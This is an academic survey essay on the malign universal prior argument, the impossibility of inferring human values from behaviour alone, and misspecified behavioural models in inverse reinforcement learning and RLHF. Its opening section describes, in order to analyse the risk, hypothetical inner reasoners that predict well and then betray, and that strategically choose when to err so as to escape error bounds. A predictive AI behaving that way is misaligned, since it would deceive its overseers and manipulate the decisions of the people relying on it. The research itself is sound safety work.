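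The original 2016 version of the argument concerns Solomonoff's prior, and its reasoners live in simulated universes. That prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a very short program can simulate a universe from its beginning until intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe, compared with at least a million bytes of data behind any important decision. If the inhabitants worked out that someone was using programs like theirs to make predictions, they could try to influence that person's decisions.

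### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that a program that predicts well and later turns harmful must be longer than one that just keeps predicting well. Xu replies that the change in behaviour adds nothing to the program's length, because it follows from the reasoner's goals and needs no separate instruction. This answers the objection only if the reasoner is itself a short program for making good predictions.

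Michael Cohen doubts that it is. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), he argues that the inhabitants of a program could not know which of their actions affect its output, because nothing in their world depends on that output. Intelligence would not help them, since they would have no evidence to reason from. Christiano answers that they could try many possible channels at once. Their task is also easier than it seems, because the rival programs, which simulate our world and happen to report exactly what one particular camera in it records, are rare too.

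Cohen also argues that a program could apply the better prior directly, with no inhabitants and so no risk of a later betrayal. Christiano thinks that writing the prior directly would take extra length in a clumsy language. Cohen sees no reason why the inhabitants would avoid that extra length, though he accepts that intuitions can reasonably differ. This seems the most important disagreement in the debate, because it also applies to neural networks. A network might well learn a better way of learning than its designers gave it, but that would be dangerous in the way Christiano describes only if the better way came with goals.

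*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises another objection, based on computing power. Beings inside a computer program could not simulate anyone using Solomonoff's prior, because no computer can calculate it. They could simulate people using a practical substitute, but a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe first is extremely slow. A commenter replied that an inner reasoner only needs to be more efficient than the method that contains it. On this view, a perfectly efficient learner would be safe, but the learners people build leave room for a more efficient reasoner inside them.

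Later writers have argued that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff's prior. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, argues that it could affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. She expects the problem to remain under a *speed prior*, which penalises slow programs. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also believes that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff's prior.

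In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he became less sceptical of the argument. Solomonoff's prior does not assume that the learner is a machine somewhere in the world. Under the prior, the data could have come from the inside of a star, so specifying that they come from a machine on an inhabited planet takes extra bits. If the inhabitants of some universe wanted to influence decisions, they would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so the hypothesis that the data come from their simulation would not need most of those extra bits.

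Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulated universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, contain a great deal of computing power, and have inhabitants who care very much about influencing other universes. Each time an important decision passes without interference, it also becomes less likely that someone is waiting to interfere.

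Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether error bounds make the worry unnecessary. One pointed out that Solomonoff's method has a bound on its total error even when program length and running time are limited. Another replied that an inner reasoner could stay well within the bound by choosing when to be wrong. The second commenter seems to be right about the bound, since a limit of 1,000 bits allows about 150 wrong answers at 99% confidence and doesn't restrict which questions they answer.

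## Separating what people want from how they reason

An AI that could predict everything a person will do might still not know what they want. Suppose Omar tells a friend that he is dieting and then takes a slice of cake. He may want to lose weight but have given in to temptation, or he may want the cake and talk about diets only to be agreeable. An AI that plans his meals should keep cake out of the house in the first case and buy more of it in the second.

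Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little behaviour alone can settle. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's reasoning, including forgetfulness, false beliefs and weakness of will. The result is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

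p(R) = π

Observation can reveal only π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the AI knows π perfectly, even for situations that never arise. Such an AI faces no problem of induction, because it has no unobserved behaviour to predict. But it still has to infer p and R from π, and many pairs of p and R produce the same π.

### Four readings of a slice of cake

If Omar's only choice is to take the cake or leave it, each of these pairs has him take it:

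| Planner | Reward for taking it | Reward for leaving it | What Omar wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: does whatever brings the most reward at once | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Perverse: does whatever brings the least reward at once | −1 | 0 | To avoid cake, though he always acts against his own wishes |
| Indifferent: takes the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Weak-willed: counts pleasures within reach five times over | 0.3 | 1 | To lose weight, more than he wants cake |

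In the last row, the cake counts as 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 when Omar is looking at it, which is more than 1. Most people who know Omar would choose this reading. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the other three *degenerate*.

Each degenerate pair fits everything Omar ever does. For the greedy planner, the reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else. When he waits at a red light, the greedy reading is that he wants to wait. The perverse reading is that he would rather walk into the traffic, and an AI that adopted it would try to help him do so.

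### Any reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is simply that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the policy. If someone claims that Omar's only wish is to own a lighthouse, some planner turns that wish into exactly the life he leads, so nothing he does can count against the claim.

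A Bayesian learner has the same difficulty. To update on Omar's behaviour, it needs the probability of that behaviour under each reward function, which depends on how probable each planner is. Until someone supplies a prior over planners, his behaviour has no effect on the odds between reward functions.

Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. An AI can resolve others by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But watching Omar in more places does not help if his planner could be making mistakes in all of them.

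A wrong guess can also lead to a bad choice. Suppose an AI must either serve Omar cake or hide it. One reward function assigns 1 to serving and −1 to hiding, and the opposite function reverses these values. The AI's *regret* is how much less reward it gets than the best choice would have given. If it serves the cake, its regret is 0 under the first function and 2 under the second. Hiding the cake swaps these figures, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 under both. Whatever the AI does, its regrets under the two functions add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

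The same reasoning works for longer sequences of choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the AI cannot rule that one out.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to another of Hume's arguments, that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The parallel is not exact, because "Omar wants to lose weight" looks like an ordinary fact about Omar. The "ought" enters when someone calls his choice to take the cake a mistake, because the AI should then help him avoid repeating it.

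### Why a simplicity prior does not help

A simplicity prior is the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that such a prior does not work here, even if we measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps.

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward function that together produce Omar's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function gives his policy, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer.
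2. Build the degenerate pairs from the policy. The indifferent planner is "follow this policy", with a reward of zero for everything. The greedy pair needs a rule that rewards whatever the policy does and a short loop that picks the highest reward.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore only slightly longer than the shortest pair of all.

A similar trick reverses any pair, including the weak-willed one, by changing the sign of every reward and having the planner change the signs back before using them. This adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, and Omar behaves exactly as before, but under the new pair he wants the opposite of everything he wanted under the original.

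The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one in which none of these conversions adds more than c bits, for some small c. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum, and each pair is within c bits of its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could give the right pair by far the shortest program, as language B did for emeralds that turn blue. Ordinary programming languages should qualify as reasonable, since the conversions need little more than loops and minus signs.

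A gap of at most c bits may still mean a large difference in probability, since 50 extra bits make a pair about a quadrillion times less likely. If the reading most people favour were the shortest, the prior could give it far more weight than the three degenerate pairs, which would contain needless additions.

A preference for shorter programs would help less against the opposite pair. A program that lists costs and picks the lowest is about as long as one that lists rewards and picks the highest, so which is shorter could depend on details of the programming language. For the degenerate pairs, it matters whether the humanly reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest possible pair.

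### The unproved part

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they note that a formal definition would itself probably solve the problem.

They argue that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. A degenerate pair does not, because a greedy Omar never makes a mistake and a perverse Omar always makes the worst one available.

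This shows that the reasonable pair is long, but not that it is much longer than the policy, which is also long because it comes from a human brain and includes Omar's response to every anchor. The same argument would also apply to physics. A law that lists everything that happens would "explain" the history of the universe, and someone could build it from the true laws with little extra code. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. Omar's wants and habits of thought may be the shortest description of his behaviour, as the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions may be of its history.

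Variation in human judgement is better evidence for the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers to a puzzle about risky choices were rational, and that some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. If people divide the same behaviour into wants and mistakes in several ways, the shortest program can match at most one of those divisions, and its length is no reason to prefer that one.

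Physicists can also test a proposed law by starting an experiment from different conditions, but nobody can give Omar new wants and see whether the same planner pursues them. The conjecture therefore seems likely to be true, but the case for it is informal.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A prior that penalises slow programs does not exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as an Omar who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

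In introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a plainer version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to the techniques engineers use to keep models simple, though Shah suspects these would also fail.

### Normative assumptions

Omar's friends easily see that he gave in, although the theorem applies to them as much as to an AI. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, which include beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, the assumption that people's actions usually bring them closer to what they want rules out the perverse reading.

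Economists also need extra assumptions to infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that neither economics nor machine learning can recover a unique set of preferences and beliefs from behaviour without further restrictions, and that the two fields add different ones. Sometimes researchers can treat the reward as known. For example, if they assume that a player who is serving wants only to win the game, they can use the player's choices to infer what the player believes about each serve. This assumption is fairly safe, but it is still a normative one.

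Even when the planner is known, behaviour may not reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this is generally true for agents who overweight immediate rewards, as people seem to.

### Evidence from speech and from the brain

What Omar says about his diet doesn't settle the matter, because talking is also behaviour and his policy already includes it. The greedy reading can explain his words by adding a reward for saying them. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, extends the point to psychology papers and Wikipedia. An AI without the right starting assumptions could treat these texts like a dishonest politician's speech, as something people produce for their own purposes and not as information about what people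 want.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The AI then understands enough to interpret the psychology literature as people intend it, and learns the rest from that literature.

In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled to separate with a few labelled examples. Armstrong considers anchoring formally very close to a taste. Paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number is a lot like paying more for it in a gold box, yet people call the first a bias and may call the second a preference. An AI could sort all the labelled examples correctly and still misjudge a new kind. Greater intelligence would not solve this, because the categories would be poorly defined.

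Some evidence supports the optimistic scenario. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that language models, like people, assume that others will act rationally. This suggests that models can learn at least some of the assumptions people use to interpret one another. But people are less rational than this assumption implies, so the models also reproduce a human mistake.

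A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Omar chooses the cake, but at breakfast he might approve of a meal plan without cake. If his wants are the same at both times and only his biases differ, the discrepancy reveals a bias. That premise is another normative assumption, and approval is also subject to biases, such as the wish to seem disciplined. The commenter expects this method to reduce, but not eliminate, the labels programmers must provide.

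Looking inside the brain might reveal more than behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. In one version she wants money, estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and calls. In the other she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, judges from his confidence that he has the better hand, and also calls. She takes the same action for opposite reasons. Someone who could read her program would see whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's behaviour. But this works only if a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and the quantities in a brain have no labels.

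In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose full program doesn't determine what it wants. The agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch back. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its will. Or it may want to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. The switch may also change what the agent wants.

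One commenter objects that we could use biology to settle the matter for a real person, by checking whether flipping the switch harms the person's evolutionary fitness. This would help only if people wanted what evolution favours. Armstrong and Mindermann reply to a similar proposal that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn a person's planner from examples. They accept the impossibility theorem, so they start by assuming that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption does not rule out a perverse planner with the opposite rewards, which would also behave consistently. They therefore also assume either that the person plans nearly perfectly or that the system already knows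 what the person wants in some of the tasks.

Their "people" were programs that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some programs planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version, which made random mistakes. A neural network learned the planner from up to 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward someone could earn by planning perfectly for the rewards the system had inferred. Averaging their results by group gives these scores:

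| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Assume good planning with random mistakes | 75% | 85% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 87% | 86% |
| Learn the planner without either assumption | 3% | 3% |

The last row shows the theorem's effect in practice. The researchers also moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the programs' moves. For the perfect planner, the system without either assumption predicted 72% of the moves correctly, compared with at most 64% for any other method, even though the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

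Shah and colleagues conclude that learning demonstrators' biases helps much less than using a neural network as the planner hurts. When they replaced the network with an exact planning program, the score for perfect demonstrators rose from about 87% to 98%. Their full results favour learning more than this comparison suggests, because the exact program assumed near-perfect planning and averaged only 48% for noisy demonstrators.

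All the demonstrators were simulated, and the researchers accept that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Even so, the experiment shows that a fairly weak normative assumption can be enough to make the data useful.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, took the rewards as known and inferred the biases. In ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, they simulated 215 drivers who paid too much or too little attention to certain vehicles. With 12 minutes of driving from each, their method reliably recovered the strength of three biases they had specified in advance.

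In a simpler simulation, a driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain this only by adding a reward for driving on ice, and even its best fit produced more erratic driving that largely avoided one of the patches. Behaviour can therefore help distinguish a driver who likes ice from one who fails to notice it, if researchers first narrow down the possible planners. The theorem still holds because it allows any planner. Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work the harder task of inferring rewards and biases together.

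### Is ordinary judgement enough?

Some readers think a few obvious judgements would rule out the bad readings. In the discussion of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one commenter describes picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He considers this enough to discard both the perverse reading, on which he wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent one, on which he did not care.

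Armstrong agrees that excluding any particular reward function is easy, but says a great many wrong ones are simpler than the right one. Excluding them all would take so much information that the programmers would in effect be writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter replies that each test excludes a large share of the remaining possibilities.

The commenter's arithmetic seems right. If each judgement ruled out half of the remaining probability, 1,000 judgements would leave only one part in 2^1000. But people make such judgements confidently only in easy cases, like the knife and the sandwich, and more easy cases would not tell an AI how to decide the hard ones. For example, people disagree about the Slovic and Tversky puzzle, and they may have no settled view on whether paying more for a gold box is a mistake.

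The obvious assumptions may also be wrong, including the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. Another commenter asks what would happen if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI with this assumption might conclude that people wanted that future.

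## Errors in the assumed link between behaviour and values

Since behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's reward function and planner, designers usually assume a planner. Researchers call this assumed planner a *behavioural model*, and the AI uses it to infer the person's values from the behaviour it observes. No model describes people exactly, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model causes a small or large error in the inferred values.

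### The three standard models

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three models. All three use a *discount rate*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The value of an action, Q*(s, a), is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing perfectly from then on.

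*Optimality* assumes that people always take an action with the highest value. *Boltzmann rationality* allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

The sum is over all available actions a′. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, their choices become closer to optimal. If Omar values salad at 2 and cake at 1, and β is 1, he takes the salad 73% of the time. An AI that assumes the same β can infer from the 73% that he values salad 1 more than cake.

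*Maximal causal entropy* assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random:

E[Σ γᵗ(Rₜ + αHₜ)]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, Hₜ is the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the choice at that step, and α is the weight of the bonus. This model differs most from Boltzmann rationality when one choice leads to others. Suppose one restaurant serves a single dish worth 1 and another serves ten dishes worth 0.9 each. With α and β both at 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational diner picks the second restaurant 48% of the time, while an entropy-maximising diner picks it 90% of the time because it offers more choices.

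### Skalse and Abate's test

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what happens when people follow one rule, g, and the AI assumes another, f. The AI observes the behaviour that g produces from the true reward function and infers a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if the inferred reward function always has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter test requires the two reward functions to rank all policies the same way. Both tests assume unlimited data, so more observation cannot fix a failure.

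The optimality model treats every action a person takes as one of the best available. It fails whenever g, the actual link between values and behaviour, is different. If Omar prefers salad but gives in to cake once a week, an AI using this model has to conclude that he likes both equally.

Boltzmann rationality does much better. It passes the basic test whenever g gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. But suppose Omar values three dinners at 3, 2 and 0, and the one he values at 0 makes him ill. He picks the best dinner 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The AI correctly infers which dinner is best, but it also infers that the other two are equally good. If the kitchen runs out of the best dinner, the AI may well serve him the one that makes him ill.

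The condition also holds only when mistakes are occasional. If Omar values salad more but chooses cake on most evenings, his best action is no longer his most likely one, and the AI will wrongly conclude that he prefers cake.

On the stricter test, Boltzmann rationality is robust only to a wrong β, and maximal causal entropy only to a wrong α. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a short account for general readers, ranks maximal causal entropy second of the three models for robustness.

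A wrong β is harmless when only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because it rescales them all equally. If Omar's β is 2 and the AI assumes 1, the AI doubles all his rewards. The scale would matter if the AI had to weigh his wishes against those of a less consistent person, since his would count for too much. It also matters for agents that trade off reward against randomness. For these agents, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss that grows with the square of the error, so the limit is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

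### A wrong discount rate

None of the three models is robust to even the smallest error in the discount rate. Skalse and Abate prove this for a very broad class of models, which should include almost any that discounts by a fixed proportion per step. The only exception is an environment where actions do not affect what happens next.

Suppose Lena halves the value of a reward for every month she has to wait. She can have a book voucher worth 1 now or a concert worth 3 in three months. The concert counts as 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375, so she takes the voucher. An AI that assumes she discounts rewards by 1% a month would count a concert worth v as 0.99³ × v, or about 0.97v. Since she turned it down, the AI concludes that v is at most 1.03, which rules out the true value of 3. With the right discount rate, it would have concluded only that v is at most 8.

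More data can make the estimate worse. If Lena is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1 and faces this choice many times, she takes the voucher 65% of the time. An AI with the right β and the wrong discount rate then infers that the concert is worth 0.39. If it later has to give her one of the two today, it will choose the voucher, although she values the concert three times as much.

If an AI assumed the wrong link between behaviour and values, its output would not reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong behavioural model still implies a well-defined reward function, which may not be the agent's own.

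Lena's case involves a large error, but small errors also compound over long delays. If a person's discount rate is 0.98 and the AI assumes 0.99, it will infer that a reward 100 steps away is worth only 36% of its true value. Studies give a fairly wide range of estimates for people's discount rates, and Skalse and Abate say that researchers typically choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

Their proof uses *potential shaping*, which moves reward from one moment to another without changing behaviour. Suppose we add 98 to the reward for entering a room and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. Someone with a discount rate of 0.98 has no reason to act differently, because 98 − 0.98 × 100 = 0. But at a rate of 0.99, the change amounts to a loss of 1. Making both numbers a thousand times larger increases that loss to 1,000, which could outweigh everything else the person wants.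 The person's behaviour is the same with or without these changes, so the AI cannot infer from it which reward function is right.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the environment. In one of their examples, a person on a slippery grid who tries to step right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reward function gives 1 for each landing, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person tries to step right under either.

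An AI that thinks the floor is firm will probably conclude that the person likes moving directly to the right. Under the second reward function, directly to the right is the only place the person wants to avoid landing.

Skalse and Abate also consider whether knowing more about the true reward function or the learner's inductive bias helps. It generally makes little difference. Their results about which rules a model tolerates also apply to any restricted set of reward functions, although a strict enough restriction can remove the cases that cause failure. For example, if only one event ever carries a reward, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are best. But Lena's example has two rewards, and the AI's wrong answer is as simple as the right one, so a simplicity prior would do little to favour the right one.

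### How large the errors can be

The original test cannot distinguish a small error from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

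They prove that with any error in the discount rate or the assumed environment, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour can be almost exact opposites on this scale, so any reward function the AI infers will be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. In the worst case, the AI's answer is no closer to the truth than a reward function picked at random.

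Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. If Omar prefers salad by only 0.01 and β is 1, he takes it 50.25% of the time, and if he prefers cake by the same amount, he takes the salad 49.75% of the time. A recording error of half a percentage point would therefore reverse the preference we infer. This hardly matters when he cares so little, but requiring reward functions to contain large numbers would not exclude such cases, because large numbers can still cancel out, as in potential shaping.

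Replacing the standard models with more realistic ones would not remove every problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive evidence that people discount *hyperbolically*. One common formula divides a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k is a measure of impatience. With a k of 1 per day, a person prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, since 15 counts as only 7.5. But the same person prefers 15 in eleven days to 10 in ten days, since these count as 1.25 and 0.91. A person with a fixed discount rate would not switch like this. Skalse and Abate proved that, for people who discount hyperbolically, even the right behavioural model is generally not enough to identify the best policy.

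### What the person could have done

A behavioural model also needs a list of the options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because he never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

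In the simulations, people crossed grids with patches of lava to reach a goal worth 2 points. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's reward function by assuming the person had chosen from a different set. Regret is how many points the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Error in the robot's list of routes | Did the person have the best route? | Average regret |
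|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some false options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some false options added | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a typical mistake did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. In the most extreme cases, every route the person actually had was bad, and the robot's list contained only the chosen route and better ones. The robot therefore took the choice as evidence that the person liked lava and long walks.

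Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the case in the last row less likely. This seems sensible, but in the peanut shopper example the robot did assume too many.

The record can also omit something the person knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor's decision can look like a mistake because the data leave out something the doctor saw. Its method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. A large change could mean that important information is missing or that the doctor made mistakes, and the decisions alone may not show which.

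### Evidence that better models help

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When an AI assumed that these people were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences about their values could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. But in many cases an AI that knew the type of bias did much better, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength. An AI that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

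Biased behaviour can reveal more about someone's values than perfect behaviour. In a simulated motorway merge, far-sighted drivers did much the same thing whichever of four reward functions they had. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while other short-sighted drivers merged normally. For an AI with correct information about how far ahead the drivers planned, watching the short-sighted ones removed about half of its uncertainty about their rewards, and watching the far-sighted ones removed almost none.

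Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Experimenters could ask volunteers to report their own reward functions, but they would then have to make assumptions about biases in the reports. This makes even the better behavioural models hard to test on real people.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, when actions can vary continuously, a person may behave almost exactly as the AI assumes and still lead it to a badly wrong reward function. Their proof uses a case where the person's probabilities differ from the AI's assumptions at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

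Their main result gives conditions under which the error stays under control:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the assumed probabilities of actions are from the real ones, and is zero when they match. The constant c describes how sharply behaviour singles out one reward function. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so a more accurate behavioural model gives a tighter guarantee.

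For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues also give an upper limit on the divergence itself, based on the error in the discount rate. This second limit can be far too loose to guarantee anything useful. With two actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount rates of 0.5 and 0.99, as in Lena's case, the limit is 1,176.

Their theorem does not contradict Skalse and Abate's, because it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, whereas Skalse and Abate's worst cases arise when several fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit usually fails in practice, and that the condition behind c is hard to interpret. They also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards, since a preference of 0.01 for salad is numerically close to a preference of 0.01 for cake. These seem to be serious limits, but they do not affect the theorem's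 more modest point that a better model can help.

Hong and colleagues also tested this claim in simulations and with data from ten people who played the game Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the landing pad. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated its policy as the true human policy. They gave the AI a series of behavioural models ranging from near-perfect play to this human policy. As the models got closer to the human policy, the AI's error fell without sudden jumps.

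This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers could also move steadily towards the right model because they already had it, whereas a designer would not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier attempts to model human error assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, although people improve with practice.

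### Worst cases and ordinary use

Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires the AI to be right for every possible reward function, so a model fails if there is a single exception. Some of their exceptions contain enormous rewards and penalties that cancel out, and few people have preferences like that. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an AI could fail their test and still do well for most reward functions. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't measure how often errors occur.

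A wrong reward function that reproduces people's behaviour may be good enough if the AI only has to imitate them in situations like those it has observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites the success of inverse reinforcement learning in predicting the paths of vehicles and guiding self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. Engineers can check such a car against what they already know about good driving, but they have no comparable check on an AI that infers what a patient or a voter wants.

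The danger is greatest when delays or circumstances change. An AI that learned Lena's tastes with the wrong discount rate would predict her choices correctly as long as the concert was three months away, but wrongly if it was tonight. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a correct reward function for every new environment or discount rate, even when the model is right.

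A designer can detect some of these errors by varying the delay. If Lena were offered the voucher and the concert for the same evening, she would choose the concert 88% of the time, and the AI would infer that it is worth 3. With a three-month wait for the concert, the same AI would infer 0.39. Assuming the concert is worth the same to her on either date, the discount rate must be wrong, and the designer can calculate the right one from the two figures. That assumption could be false if, say, she prefers outdoor concerts in summer.

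Even if the AI has the right discount rate, it has to decide whether to use it when planning for her. It could treat her impatience as part of what she wants and give her the voucher, or treat it as a mistake and make her wait for the concert. Her behaviour is the same under both interpretations, so the choice depends on a normative assumption.

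## Assumptions about people in preference data and language models

Developers of chatbots seldom infer values from everyday choices like Lena's. They usually pay people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model on the comparisons. They still need a behavioural model to decide what a rater's choice implies about the two answers. Pretraining on text also builds assumptions about how people think into the chatbot.

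### From ratings to scores

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley-Terry formula*:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a β of 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

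Fitting scores in this way relies on four assumptions:

- Every answer has a single value, which is the same for all raters.
- Raters make mistakes at random, and mistakes are rarer when the two values are further apart.
- Once the scores are known, one judgement carries no information about another.
- Raters see everything about the answers that matters to them.

The first assumption can fail even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts even splits where the raters divided two to one.

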